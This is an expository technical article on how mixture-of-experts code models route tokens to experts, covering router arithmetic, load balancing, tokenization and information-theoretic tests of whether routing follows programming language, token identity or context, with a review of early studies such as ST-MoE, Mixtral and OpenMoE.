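# Expert routing in mixture-of-experts code models: programming language, token identity and context

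## How a mixture-of-experts code model sends tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on any one piece of input. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the design as a standard architecture for large language models, and several developers have used it for models that specialise in writing and editing code. Expert routing is the step that picks the experts. For source code, the choice could depend on the programming language of the file, the individual word or symbol, or the code around it. Knowing which of these it depends on matters to anyone who hopes to understand a large model by studying its parts, because they can name, test and perhaps remove an expert that has a clear function.

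### Inside one layer

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. A language model represents each token as a vector, usually a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately.

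In a dense model, one feed-forward network per layer processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with several, called experts, each far smaller than a complete language model. A small learned network, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) explains that the purpose is to increase the model's capacity without using all of it for every token. Routing happens separately for each token at each of these layers, so two tokens from the same line of code can go to different experts.

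The router itself is a single matrix multiplication. Let $h$ be the hidden state, a vector of $D$ numbers, and let $P$ be a matrix that the model learns in training, with one row of $D$ numbers for each expert. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the scores are

$$g = P h$$

so the score $g_e$ of expert $e$ is the dot product of row $e$ with the hidden state. Under top-k routing, only the $k$ experts with the highest scores process the token. If $S$ is the set of those experts, the output of the layer is

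$$\mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h)$$

where $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is the feed-forward network of expert $e$ and $s_e$ is its weight. The weights usually come from the softmax function, $s_e = \exp(g_e) / \sum_j \exp(g_j)$, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The model adds the output to the hidden state and hands the result to the next layer.

In this example, the token `in` from the Python line `for x in items:` passes through a layer with four experts and $k = 2$. The numbers are illustrative, the hidden state has only three entries, and the example leaves out the rescaling that real models apply before the router. After attention, the token has the hidden state $h = (1, 2, -1)$.

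| Expert | Row of $P$ | Score | Softmax weight | Weight after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | – |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | – |

Only experts 2 and 3 run for this token. Their softmax weights sum to only 0.88, and many models rescale them to sum to one, as in the last column. Without that step, as ElKady and colleagues point out, a token with nearly equal scores for all experts would get a small output merely because most of the weight fell on experts that did not run. If expert 2 returns (1, 0, 2) and expert 3 returns (0, 4, −1), the weighted sum is (0.73, 1.08, 1.19), and the new hidden state is (1.73, 3.08, 0.19).

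In `if x in items:`, the same token `in` tests for membership instead of introducing a loop. Attention might leave it with the hidden state (1, 0.5, 0.5). The scores would then be 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the layer would run experts 1 and 3. Only one of the two experts has changed, although the token and programming language are the same. How often this happens in real models has to be measured.

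The hidden state is the router's only input. The language of the file and the token's entry in the vocabulary can affect the scores only through $h$. Since the router is linear, Wang and colleagues argue, tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores:

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

Different hidden states can select the same experts. In the example, a hidden state of (1, 4, −1) would also select experts 2 and 3, even though its second entry is very different. Explaining the choice of expert therefore means finding which information in the hidden state affects the scores computed from the rows of $P$.

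Many models also have shared experts, which process every token and which the router does not select. In the DeepSeekMoE design, on which the Chinese company DeepSeek builds its models, shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that all contexts need, so that the other experts do not each learn it again. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. The designers first cut each large expert into $m$ smaller ones, which turns $N$ experts with $K$ active into $mN$ experts with $mK$ active. They then set aside $K_s$ of the small experts as shared, and the router selects $mK - K_s$ of the remaining $mN - K_s$. With 16 experts, two active, a fourfold cut and two shared experts, each token would use the two shared experts and six of the other 62. The output of the layer then has a fixed part and a routed part:

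$$\sum_{\text{shared}} \mathrm{FFN}_i(h) + \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h)$$

A chart of which tokens reach which routed experts omits the first sum, which is what the shared experts add for every token. Some models have no shared experts, though. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a general model from Alibaba's Qwen team. It has 128 experts per layer and selects eight for each token.

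### Load balancing and upcycling

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to the few experts that happened to do well early in training. Those experts then get most of the training signal, so the router sends them even more tokens. ElKady and colleagues describe the result as a model with 128 experts that effectively uses only a handful.

Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that grows as the use of the experts becomes more uneven. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, a project that trained a family of open general models on an unusually large share of code, give it as

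$$L_b = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} m_i P_i$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $m_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ (unrelated to the matrix $P$) is the softmax weight of expert $i$, which in practice means its average over a batch of text. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to just one. Perfectly even use gives $4 \times 4 \times (1/4 \times 1/4) = 1$. If every token goes to the same expert with a weight near one, the loss is about 4. The fractions $m_i$ come from a hard selection, which gradient descent cannot adjust, so the $P_i$ carry the training signal.

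This formula doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. A router could satisfy it by sending all the Python to one expert and all the Java to another, provided the two languages were equally common, or by following any other rule that divides the tokens evenly. Balancing also sends some tokens to experts that suit them less well. Newer models often rely on a different mechanism. For instance, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) mainly adjusts a bias for each expert and keeps only a slight balance loss, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence. The strength of the balancing and the variety of text over which developers compute it affect how much the experts specialise, which is one reason studies of different models can disagree.

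Mixture-of-experts models also differ in how their training starts. Developers can train all the experts from random values, or they can copy the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model into several experts. Copying, known as upcycling, avoids training from scratch. Qwen1.5-MoE, a general model, was made this way from the dense Qwen-1.8B. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) lists it with 60 routed experts, of which four are active, and four shared ones. Exact copies compute the same function, so at first it makes no difference which of them a token reaches. Any specialisation has to develop during later training, and it may remain limited. Wang and colleagues note that the experts of Mixtral, a general model from the French company Mistral, show little specialisation, and they call upcycling the likely cause. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture about one model.

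### What a tokenizer does to code

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries, and represents any text as a sequence of those entries. Many models use a vocabulary built by byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring entries in a large sample as a new entry, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent strings, such as `return` or a run of eight spaces, can become single tokens. The tokenizer splits a rare name such as `calculate_invoice_total` into several tokens, not necessarily where a programmer would split it.

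A short function shows what the resulting mixture looks like:

```python
def total(items):
    s = 0
    for x in items:
        s += x
    return s
```

The function has 28 units if each name, symbol, line ending and stretch of indentation counts as one. Nine are newlines or indentation, eight are names the programmer chose, six are brackets, colons and operators, and one is a number. Only four are Python keywords. Three of these, `for`, `in` and `return`, also occur in many other languages and in English prose, and the fourth, `def`, is also a keyword in Ruby. Real tokenizers would count somewhat differently, since some merge a bracket with the colon after it or a newline with the spaces that follow. But the proportions are typical of code, because every line ends, blocks need markers for where they begin and end, and a variable is useful only if its name is used again.

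Xue and colleagues found the same skew in training. One of their small models predicted over 80% of tokens correctly on code from GitHub, and they infer that this is because code contains many easy tokens, such as newlines and tabs. Such tokens can mislead any study of routing, because an average over all the tokens in a file is largely an average over layout and punctuation, much of which looks alike across programming languages.

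### Code-specialised models of this kind

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes two open models from DeepSeek, with 236 billion and 16 billion parameters. The smaller one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, is easier for researchers to run. The data for their further training was 60% source code, 10% mathematics and 30% natural language, and the code covered 338 programming languages. The models keep the architecture settings of the general models DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. According to *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 27 layers, and all but the first have experts.

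The Qwen3-Coder models are more recent. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct lists 62 layers with 160 experts each and mentions no shared expert. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which followed in 2026, is smaller overall but has many more experts per layer, with 48 layers of 512 experts each according to its Qwen model card.

| Model | Parameters, total / active | Routed experts per layer | $k$ | Shared experts |
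|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16B / 2.4B | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct | 480B / 35B | 160 | 8 | none listed |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80B / 3B | 512 | 10 | 1 |

With four experts and $k = 2$, there are six possible pairs, whereas one layer of Qwen3-Coder-Next has about $3 \times 10^{20}$ possible sets of ten. The whole model has 24,576 routed experts, and each token passes through 480 of them.

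DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next both began as general models. DeepSeek took an intermediate version of DeepSeek-V2, already trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, and trained it on 6 trillion more. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes similar further training of Qwen3-Next, with code in 370 programming languages. The routers in both models had learned to divide up general text before the specialised training started, so any division found in them may partly predate that training. The Qwen report also uses the term "expert models", unrelated to routing, for complete models that the team trained for areas such as web development and then distilled into a single model.

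### Three candidate answers

The token `in` can serve as a test case for what the router's rows respond to in code, since it occurs in Python loops, Python membership tests, JavaScript loops and English comments.

If the programming language determines routing, the token `in` goes to one group of experts in a Python file and to another in a JavaScript file, and the other tokens in the Python file tend to go to the Python group too. This would be the best outcome for someone who hopes to interpret the model as a set of modules, because they could label experts by language, look for the source of a Python error among the Python experts, and remove the other experts when a user writes only Python. The labels would have to be loose, though. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite has 64 routed experts per layer for 338 languages, so it can't have one for each. Qwen3-Coder-Next has enough experts for that, but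 if they are used equally, each receives about 2% of all tokens, and most of its 370 languages must supply far less than that. ElKady and colleagues also caution that experts are not predefined modules such as "the code expert", and that their roles develop in training.

If token identity determines the routing, `in` reaches the same experts in all four settings, and routing amounts to a lookup table from vocabulary entries to experts. Such a table is easy to write down, and a developer can even build it in by hand. In the first three expert layers of the general model *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed hash function, rather than a learned router, selects the experts based on the token's number in the vocabulary. The modules would be real but rather shallow, because an expert's label would be a list of tokens. The list would not show what the expert computes for those tokens or where the model stores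 its knowledge of Python.

If context decides, the model sends `in` to different experts depending on what comes before it, for example whether it is part of a loop or a membership test. The language of a file is also part of the context, because the model can infer it only from the text, so the third answer means that context matters beyond the language. Experts might then correspond to functions within a program, which would make them informative modules, or to unnamed features of the hidden state. Wang and colleagues lean towards the second, more pessimistic reading and conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the geometry of hidden states, which remains an open problem even for dense models.

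More than one of these answers can also be true. One may apply in the early layers and another in the later ones, or their proportions may differ between models. They are hard to tell apart in ordinary files because a Python file differs from a Java file in both its language and its tokens.

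## How to separate routing by language from routing by token

Researchers usually study how language affects routing by charting each expert's share of the tokens in each language. For example, they run a model on samples of Python and Java and count how many tokens of each reach every expert in a layer. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) plots such shares for three of Mixtral's layers, but compares sources of text instead of programming languages. An expert that receives a much larger share of the Java than of the Python looks like a Java expert, and if all the shares match, routing seems not to depend on language. Either conclusion can be wrong, as two invented examples show.

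### A false Java expert

Suppose a layer has three experts and sends each token to one of them. The router goes by the token alone.

| Expert | Tokens it receives | Share of Python tokens | Share of Java tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | indentation | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | braces and semicolons | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | all others | 55% | 50% |

Expert 2 receives six times as large a share of Java tokens as of Python tokens, entirely because Java code contains more braces and semicolons. The router sends it the brace that opens a Python dictionary just as it sends it a Java brace, but a chart of routing by language makes it look like a Java expert.

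Any measure that starts from the same shares has this weakness. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies human languages in the general model Qwen3-30B-A3B. It adds up an expert's routing frequencies over all the languages and calls the expert exclusive to one language if that language supplies more than a set fraction of the sum. For Expert 2, the Java fraction is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86, so any threshold below that would make the expert exclusive to Java. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cautions more generally that routing can differ between tasks merely because the hidden states differ, even if no expert has a well-defined skill.

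### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A token's programming language and the expert that processed it share information if knowing the language makes the expert easier to guess, and their mutual information is zero if it doesn't help. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

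Let $E$ be the expert, $T$ the token and $L$ the language. The uncertainty about the expert before any hint is its entropy, and the mutual information is the drop in entropy that the hint brings:

$$H(E) = -\sum_e p(e) \log_2 p(e), \qquad I(E;L) = H(E) - H(E \mid L)$$

Here $H(E \mid L)$ is the average uncertainty about the expert that remains when the language is known. If Python and Java are equally common in the example, the three experts receive 30%, 17.5% and 52.5% of all tokens, and $H(E)$ is 1.45 bits. The entropy is 1.22 bits within Python and 1.49 within Java, or 1.35 on average. Knowing the language therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.10 bits.

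The question about routing, however, is whether the language still helps someone who already knows the token. The chain rule of information theory separates the two contributions:

$$I(E;T,L) = I(E;T) + I(E;L \mid T)$$

The left side is the information about the expert that the token and the language provide together. On the right, $I(E;T)$ is the information the token provides alone, and $I(E;L \mid T)$ is what the language adds. To compute the added part, a researcher measures the mutual information between expert and language among the occurrences of each vocabulary entry, then averages the results, weighted by how often each entry occurs.

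In the example, the token determines the expert, so $I(E;T)$ is the full 1.45 bits and $I(E;L \mid T)$ is zero. The chart reflects $I(E;L)$, which does not appear in the equation.

The chain rule also works with the language first, which splits the total into 0.10 bits from the language and 1.35 from the token. Both carry the same 0.10 bits of information, which *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) calls redundancy. Putting the token first assigns all the redundancy to the token. This is a convention, but a sensible one, because a lookup table from vocabulary entries to experts would produce the same routing without any information about the language.

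Under this convention, the keyword `elif` contributes nothing to $I(E;L \mid T)$, however the router responds to it, because it occurs in Python and practically never in Java, so the token already identifies the language. Only tokens that occur in both languages can provide evidence that the language affects routing.

### A flat chart that hides the language

In the other example, a layer has two experts, A and B, and the code consists only of the tokens `if` and `return`, each equally common in both languages.

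| | `if` | `return` |
|---|---|---|
| Python | A | B |
| Java | B | A |

Each expert receives half the Python and half the Java, so the chart by language is flat and $I(E;L)$ is zero. A chart by token would also be flat, because half of all `if` tokens go to A and half to B. But once the token is known, the language determines the expert, so $I(E;L \mid T)$ is 1 bit.

This pattern is exclusive-or, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives as the standard case of synergy, where two sources together provide information that neither provides alone. It is also a counterexample to the formal proposition in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* that routing distributions must differ whenever hidden-state distributions do. Python and Java have identical expert frequencies here, even though their hidden states must differ for `if` to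 reach different experts in the two languages.

A perfect reversal is an extreme case. If the hidden state were just the sum of a token part and a language part, a linear router could not produce a perfect reversal, because changing the language would shift the scores of A and B in the same way for `if` as for `return`. Earlier layers would first have to form a combined feature such as "Python `if`". Their feed-forward networks can do that, so milder versions of the pattern are quite possible.

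Load balancing can also make expert use look similar across languages. Most files contain a single language, so a penalty on uneven expert use within each sequence pushes the model towards even use within each language. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches use their experts equally for texts on different topics, which they describe as a loss of specialisation. Equal totals do not establish such a loss, though, because the same tokens may still go to different experts in different texts.

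The difference between $I(E;L \mid T)$ and $I(E;L)$, known as interaction information, summarises each example in one number, −0.10 bits in the first and +1 bit in the second. Its drawback, as Williams and Beer show, is that it mixes redundancy with synergy, so a layer with equal amounts of both would score zero.

### Estimates from real models

Routers usually select several experts per token, so a researcher has to decide what $E$ stands for. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) keeps only the highest-scoring expert, which discards the other selections. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) spreads each token over the experts in proportion to the router's probabilities, which can give weight to experts that never ran.

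Small samples are a more serious problem, because they make mutual information look larger than it is. Even if the language has no effect, chance will send a few more Python tokens to some experts and a few more Java tokens to others. For $N$ tokens, a standard approximation puts the average error at

$$\frac{(\text{experts} - 1)(\text{languages} - 1)}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With 256 experts, two languages and 2,000 tokens, that is about 0.09 bits, almost as much as the false Java expert produced. The conditional version needs enough occurrences of each token, so it is least reliable for rare ones.

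The usual remedy is to shuffle the data and measure again. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* reassigns experts at random within each layer, keeping the number of tokens per expert the same, and reports how far the original score exceeds the shuffled one. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applies the same idea to single experts. It scores each expert by comparing the mix of tokens it receives with the mix in the whole layer, then subtracts the average score for the same number of tokens drawn at random from the layer's mix.

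Neither correction would resolve the first example, because Expert 2 does receive a different mix of tokens, and a larger sample would only confirm it. To test $I(E;L \mid T)$, the shuffle has to exchange language labels only among occurrences of the same token. It should also move whole programs at a time, since tokens from one program are not independent. The study of bilingual models takes a similar precaution with a sentence-level permutation test.

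### Jaccard similarity and its chance level

Many studies avoid the choice of a single $E$ by comparing whole sets of experts. If one token uses the set $A$ and another uses the set $B$, their Jaccard similarity is the number of experts they share divided by the number that either uses:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two tokens with eight experts each, four of them in common, use 12 experts between them, so their similarity is 4/12, or 0.33.

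A similarity is hard to interpret without knowing the value expected by chance. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) derive the expected overlap of two random sets of $k$ experts out of $N$ in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*. Each expert in one set has a $k/N$ probability of being in the other, so the sets share $k^2/N$ experts on average. For sets of 8 from 256, that is 64/256 = 0.25, and the similarity is about 0.25 / (16 − 0.25) = 0.016. (Averaging the ratio itself gives 0.017.) For Mixtral, which selects two of eight experts, the chance level is about 0.18. A similarity of 0.2 is therefore barely above chance in Mixtral but more than ten times chance in a model that selects 8 of 256 experts. For this reason, Olson and colleagues rescale the number of shared experts so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical sets.

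This baseline assumes that all experts are equally popular. If expert $i$ processes a fraction $p_i$ of the tokens, two unrelated tokens both use it with probability $p_i^2$, and the expected overlap is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

When every $p_i$ equals $k/N$, the sum is $k^2/N$ again. Any unevenness makes it larger.

Uneven expert use can raise chance overlap well above the uniform baseline. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) measures routing in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model, while it writes C code, and uses a uniform baseline of 0.016. But in layer 14, one expert is among the eight selected at 67% of token positions. That expert alone adds 0.67², or 0.45, to the expected number of shared experts, while the uniform calculation gives 0.25 for all 256 experts combined. If the other 255 were used equally, the chance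 level would be about 0.04, and it is probably higher because their use is also uneven. Reporting overlap as a multiple of the uniform baseline therefore overstates how much two tokens have in common.

Ecologists compare species in the same way, by the islands or lakes where both occur. In *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) show that if two species occur independently in fractions $p$ and $q$ of the places, their expected similarity is $pq/(p+q-pq)$. They subtract this value from the observed similarity. If tokens are the species and experts are the islands, each token occupies 8/256 of the islands, and the formula again gives 0.016. The formula corrects for common species but not for islands where nearly every species lives, which correspond to popular experts.

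A high Gini coefficient for expert contributions is a sign that the uniform baseline is too low. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports this coefficient for each layer. It is 0 if all experts contribute equally and approaches 1 if a few contribute nearly everything. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026), which studies image classes, compares the overlap between two classes with the overlap that each typically has with all the others.

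### A test that can decide

The decisive test needs the same tasks written in several programming languages. The XLCoST benchmark contains aligned snippets of this kind. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) have already logged 208.5 million routing records from 878 XLCoST prompts for the general model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They were looking for layers that tolerate the removal of experts, and their prompts ask for translations, so two languages appear in the same context. A test of routing by language should run each program through the model separately.

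The researcher then picks tokens with the same vocabulary number in both languages, such as `if`, `return` or an opening bracket, and records their experts in every layer. Take `return` in the Python solution to one task. Its experts are compared with those for `return` in the Python solution to another task, and then with those for `return` in the Java solution to that other task. Both pairs differ in the task, but only the Python–Java pair differs in language. The possible answers predict different results:

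| Comparison | If the token decides | If the language decides | If other context decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` in two Python programs | high overlap | high overlap | variable overlap |
| `return` in a Python and a Java program | high overlap | low overlap | equally variable overlap |
| `return` and `if` in two Python programs | near chance | high overlap | near chance |

The key quantity is the gap between the average similarity within languages and the similarity across them:

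$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(J_{\text{Python, Python}} + J_{\text{Java, Java}}\right) - J_{\text{Python, Java}}$$

The test gives the right answer in both cases. For the false Java expert, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0 because a brace always goes to Expert 2. For the flat chart, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1 because `if` always goes to the same expert within a language and never to the same one across languages.

It also controls for popular experts. Suppose a given token uses expert $i$ at rate $p_i$ in Python and $q_i$ in Java. If the researcher counts shared experts instead of taking the Jaccard ratio, the expected gap is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$. An expert that is equally popular for this token in both languages cancels out, and the expected gap is zero only if all the rates match. Sampling noise can still produce a small gap, so the researcher must also shuffle whole programs.

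Researchers have made this comparison with English words. Olson and colleagues took about 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word, either in the same sense or in different senses. In DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, and in two Mixtral models, the word's two uses shared fewer experts when the senses differed, and this gap was larger in the intermediate layers. Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, used the same sentences with the Switch transformer, an older general encoder-decoder model that sends each token to one expert. The gap was largest in the middle layers of the encoder and small throughout the decoder. Averaging over all layers would have hidden these differences, so a test on code should report each layer separately. It should also separate results by token type, or newlines and indentation will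 dominate them.

It also matters when the experts are recorded. A language model reads one token and predicts the next, so two sets of experts could be associated with `in` in `for x in items:`. The first runs when the model reads `x` and predicts `in`, and the second runs when it reads `in` itself. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, record the first set because they want to know which experts produced a token. At that point the model has not yet read `in`, so the router's input comes from `x` and the text before it. A test of token identity needs the second set. The same study uses a form of Jaccard similarity that takes the experts' weights into account. If two tokens use the same two experts, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 for one token and 0.27 and 0.73 for the other, the ordinary similarity is 1 and the weighted similarity is 0.37.

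Language given the token is itself one kind of context, so the chain rule can be carried one step further, with $C$ for all the text before the token:

$$H(E) = I(E;T) + I(E;L \mid T) + I(E;C \mid T,L)$$

A trained router normally makes no random choices, so the token and the preceding text together determine the expert, and the terms on the right add up to the full entropy. These terms correspond to the three candidate answers: token identity, programming language, and context beyond the language.

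If the same token is routed differently in Python and Java, $I(E;L \mid T)$ is above zero, but the router may be responding to local context rather than to the language itself. The language also determines a token's immediate neighbours and often its role. In JavaScript, for example, a loop with `in` runs through the keys of an object, whereas in Python it usually runs through the items of a list. To separate the language from these local differences, a researcher can place the same line, such as `total = total + x`, after the beginning of a Python file and after the beginning of a JavaScript file. The line is valid in both languages, and the tokens just before its last token are the same in both files. If the experts for that last token still differ more between the two languages than between two Python files, the router is responding to information from further back in the file.

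## 2022 to 2024: no experts for programming languages, and a case for token identity

The first studies of routing in large language models had none of these controls. Researchers read through the tokens that reached each expert, or charted expert use by source of text. Between 2022 and 2024 they looked for experts that handle a single programming language and found none, and one team concluded that routing depends mostly on the token itself.

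### Multilingual experts that do not divide by language

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, inspected a general-purpose Google model with 4.1 billion parameters. Its encoder reads text in which placeholders called sentinel tokens replace some stretches, and its decoder writes the missing stretches. The encoder and decoder each have six expert layers, with 32 experts per layer. The researchers passed a batch of text through the model and checked by hand which tokens went to which experts.

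Some encoder experts received mainly punctuation, and others received verbs, proper names or numbers. At least one expert in every encoder layer specialised in sentinel tokens. The decoder showed no such specialisation. The entropy of routing for sentinel tokens, measured with natural logarithms, was between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder layers and 3.4 in the decoder, close to the 3.5 that perfectly even routing over 32 experts would give. However, Zoph and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked the encoder examples from many cases with no clear pattern.

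They then examined a version of the model trained on web text in over 100 languages. Its encoder experts also specialised, but the researchers found none that handled just one language, even though language seems a natural way to divide the work. For example, one expert received both the English "for" and the French "pour", and another received articles and conjunctions in several languages.

They attribute this to load balancing. The model applied its load-balancing loss separately to small groups of tokens, usually from two to four sequences, so each group contained at most a few languages. Suppose a group is entirely in French and the router divides its tokens evenly among four of the 32 experts, sending each token to one expert. The loss is then $32 \times 4 \times (1/4 \times 1/4) = 8$, compared with 1 if the router used all 32 evenly. The penalty therefore pushes every expert to handle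 every language. The same applies to code files in a single programming language.

Zoph and colleagues also tried balancing over the whole batch, but this usually made both the balance and the model worse. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Demons in the Detail*, which compared balancing over small batches and over the whole batch in general models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters. When they balanced over small batches, expert use was nearly even for literature and only slightly uneven for code and mathematics, and no expert received more than 15% of the tokens from any of these domains. When they balanced over the whole batch, clear preferences appeared, with many experts receiving over 20% of the mathematics tokens, and the models predicted text better.

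Other results from general models support this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two balancing methods on three domains of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Experts specialised more under the method that does not enforce balance within each sequence. Changing how the router selects experts can have a similar effect. In *ReMoE* (2024), a small model whose router can run a varying number of experts per token sent over half the tokens from GitHub, arXiv and the question-and-answer site StackExchange to a single expert in one middle layer. A comparable model with an ordinary router used its experts about equally for every source. The early models may therefore lack programming-language experts because of how developers trained them. But none of these comparisons separates one programming language from another, so they don't establish that looser balancing would produce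 a Python expert.

### Mixtral: syntax rather than topic

For *Mixtral of Experts* (January 2024), Mistral's researchers tested whether Mixtral's experts specialized in subjects such as biology or philosophy. They ran the model on text from the Pile, including arXiv papers, biology abstracts, philosophy papers, Wikipedia articles and GitHub code, and charted expert use in the first layer, a middle layer and the last of its 32 layers. They were surprised to find that the model used its experts in very similar proportions for arXiv, biology and philosophy in all three layers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly, which they attributed to the set's artificial and narrow content. They treated all GitHub code as one category, so the charts could not show whether any expert specialized in Python or Java.

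The researchers also coloured each token in a few samples by its first-choice expert. In Python code, indentation always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, and the word `self` often went to a single expert. They concluded that routing follows syntax more than subject. But "syntax" is ambiguous here, because indentation and `self` are specific vocabulary entries as well as parts of Python's grammar, and a lookup table from tokens to experts would produce the same colours.

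Another of their measurements is harder to explain with such a table. They counted how often two consecutive tokens went to the same expert. For GitHub, the results were:

| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first choice | 14.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| At least one expert in common | 49.9% | 66.9% | 49.2% | 46% |

In the middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert more than twice as often as chance predicts. Neighbours are usually different vocabulary entries, so a table that ignores context would not be expected to send them to the same expert. The repeats suggest that the router responds to something the neighbours share, such as the text before them. This is only weak evidence, because code also contains runs of similar tokens, and a generally popular expert produces repeats too. In the other sources,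 23.6% to 28.4% of neighbouring tokens had the same first choice in the middle layer, so code was not unusual.

*RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the analysis on a newer general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, and again found little variation by source. The paper adds that an expert could have many narrow specialities and still produce a flat chart if they are spread evenly over the sources.

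### OpenMoE and context-independent specialisation

The OpenMoE project was the first of these to chart programming languages separately. Its main model, OpenMoE-8B/32E, has 24 layers, and every sixth layer contains experts. Each of these four expert layers has one shared expert and 32 routed experts, and the router selects two of the routed experts for each token. The developers trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Code made up 52.25% of the training data for the first 780 billion tokens and 15% after that. OpenMoE is a general model, but its early share of code was close to the 60% that DeepSeek used in the further training of DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

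Xue and colleagues first compared sources of text and found that most experts did not specialise in any of them. Expert 21 received slightly more code, and expert 10 slightly more text from books. They then compared four programming languages: Assembly, BlitzMax (a dialect of BASIC), Java and Python. Each sample contained between about 50,000 and 80,000 tokens. The distribution of tokens across experts was again similar for all four. Experts showed no significant specialisation even for Assembly and BlitzMax, which are much rarer in training data than the other two.

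Human languages gave a clearer split. The team ran the model on translations of TED talks in 12 languages. Tokens from both simplified and traditional Chinese went especially often to experts 5 and 16, and tokens from both Japanese and Korean went unusually often to expert 14. Since the texts were translations of one another, their subjects can't explain the difference. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tokenizer was the cause. It has 256,000 vocabulary entries, and different human languages usually have different tokens. Java and Python, by contrast, share the Latin alphabet, digits, and many symbols and English words.

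This result seems to conflict with that of Zoph and colleagues, whose experts each handled several languages. The training data may explain the difference. OpenMoE's contained little multilingual text, so the load-balancing loss was rarely applied to Japanese or Chinese and had little effect on how their tokens were spread over the experts. The pattern of dropped tokens fits this explanation. Each OpenMoE expert can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and the model drops any excess, so those tokens skip the expert. OpenMoE's developers found that it dropped few tokens on ordinary training data but many on multilingual text, because the multilingual tokens crowded into too few experts.

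Xue and colleagues tested the role of the tokenizer by charting which experts received particular tokens. The token "ed" ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be an article or the beginning of "another". Both tokens went mostly to a few experts, even though the surrounding text varied widely. The team concluded that the router chooses experts by the token's ID in the vocabulary, with minimal influence from context, and called this context-independent specialisation.

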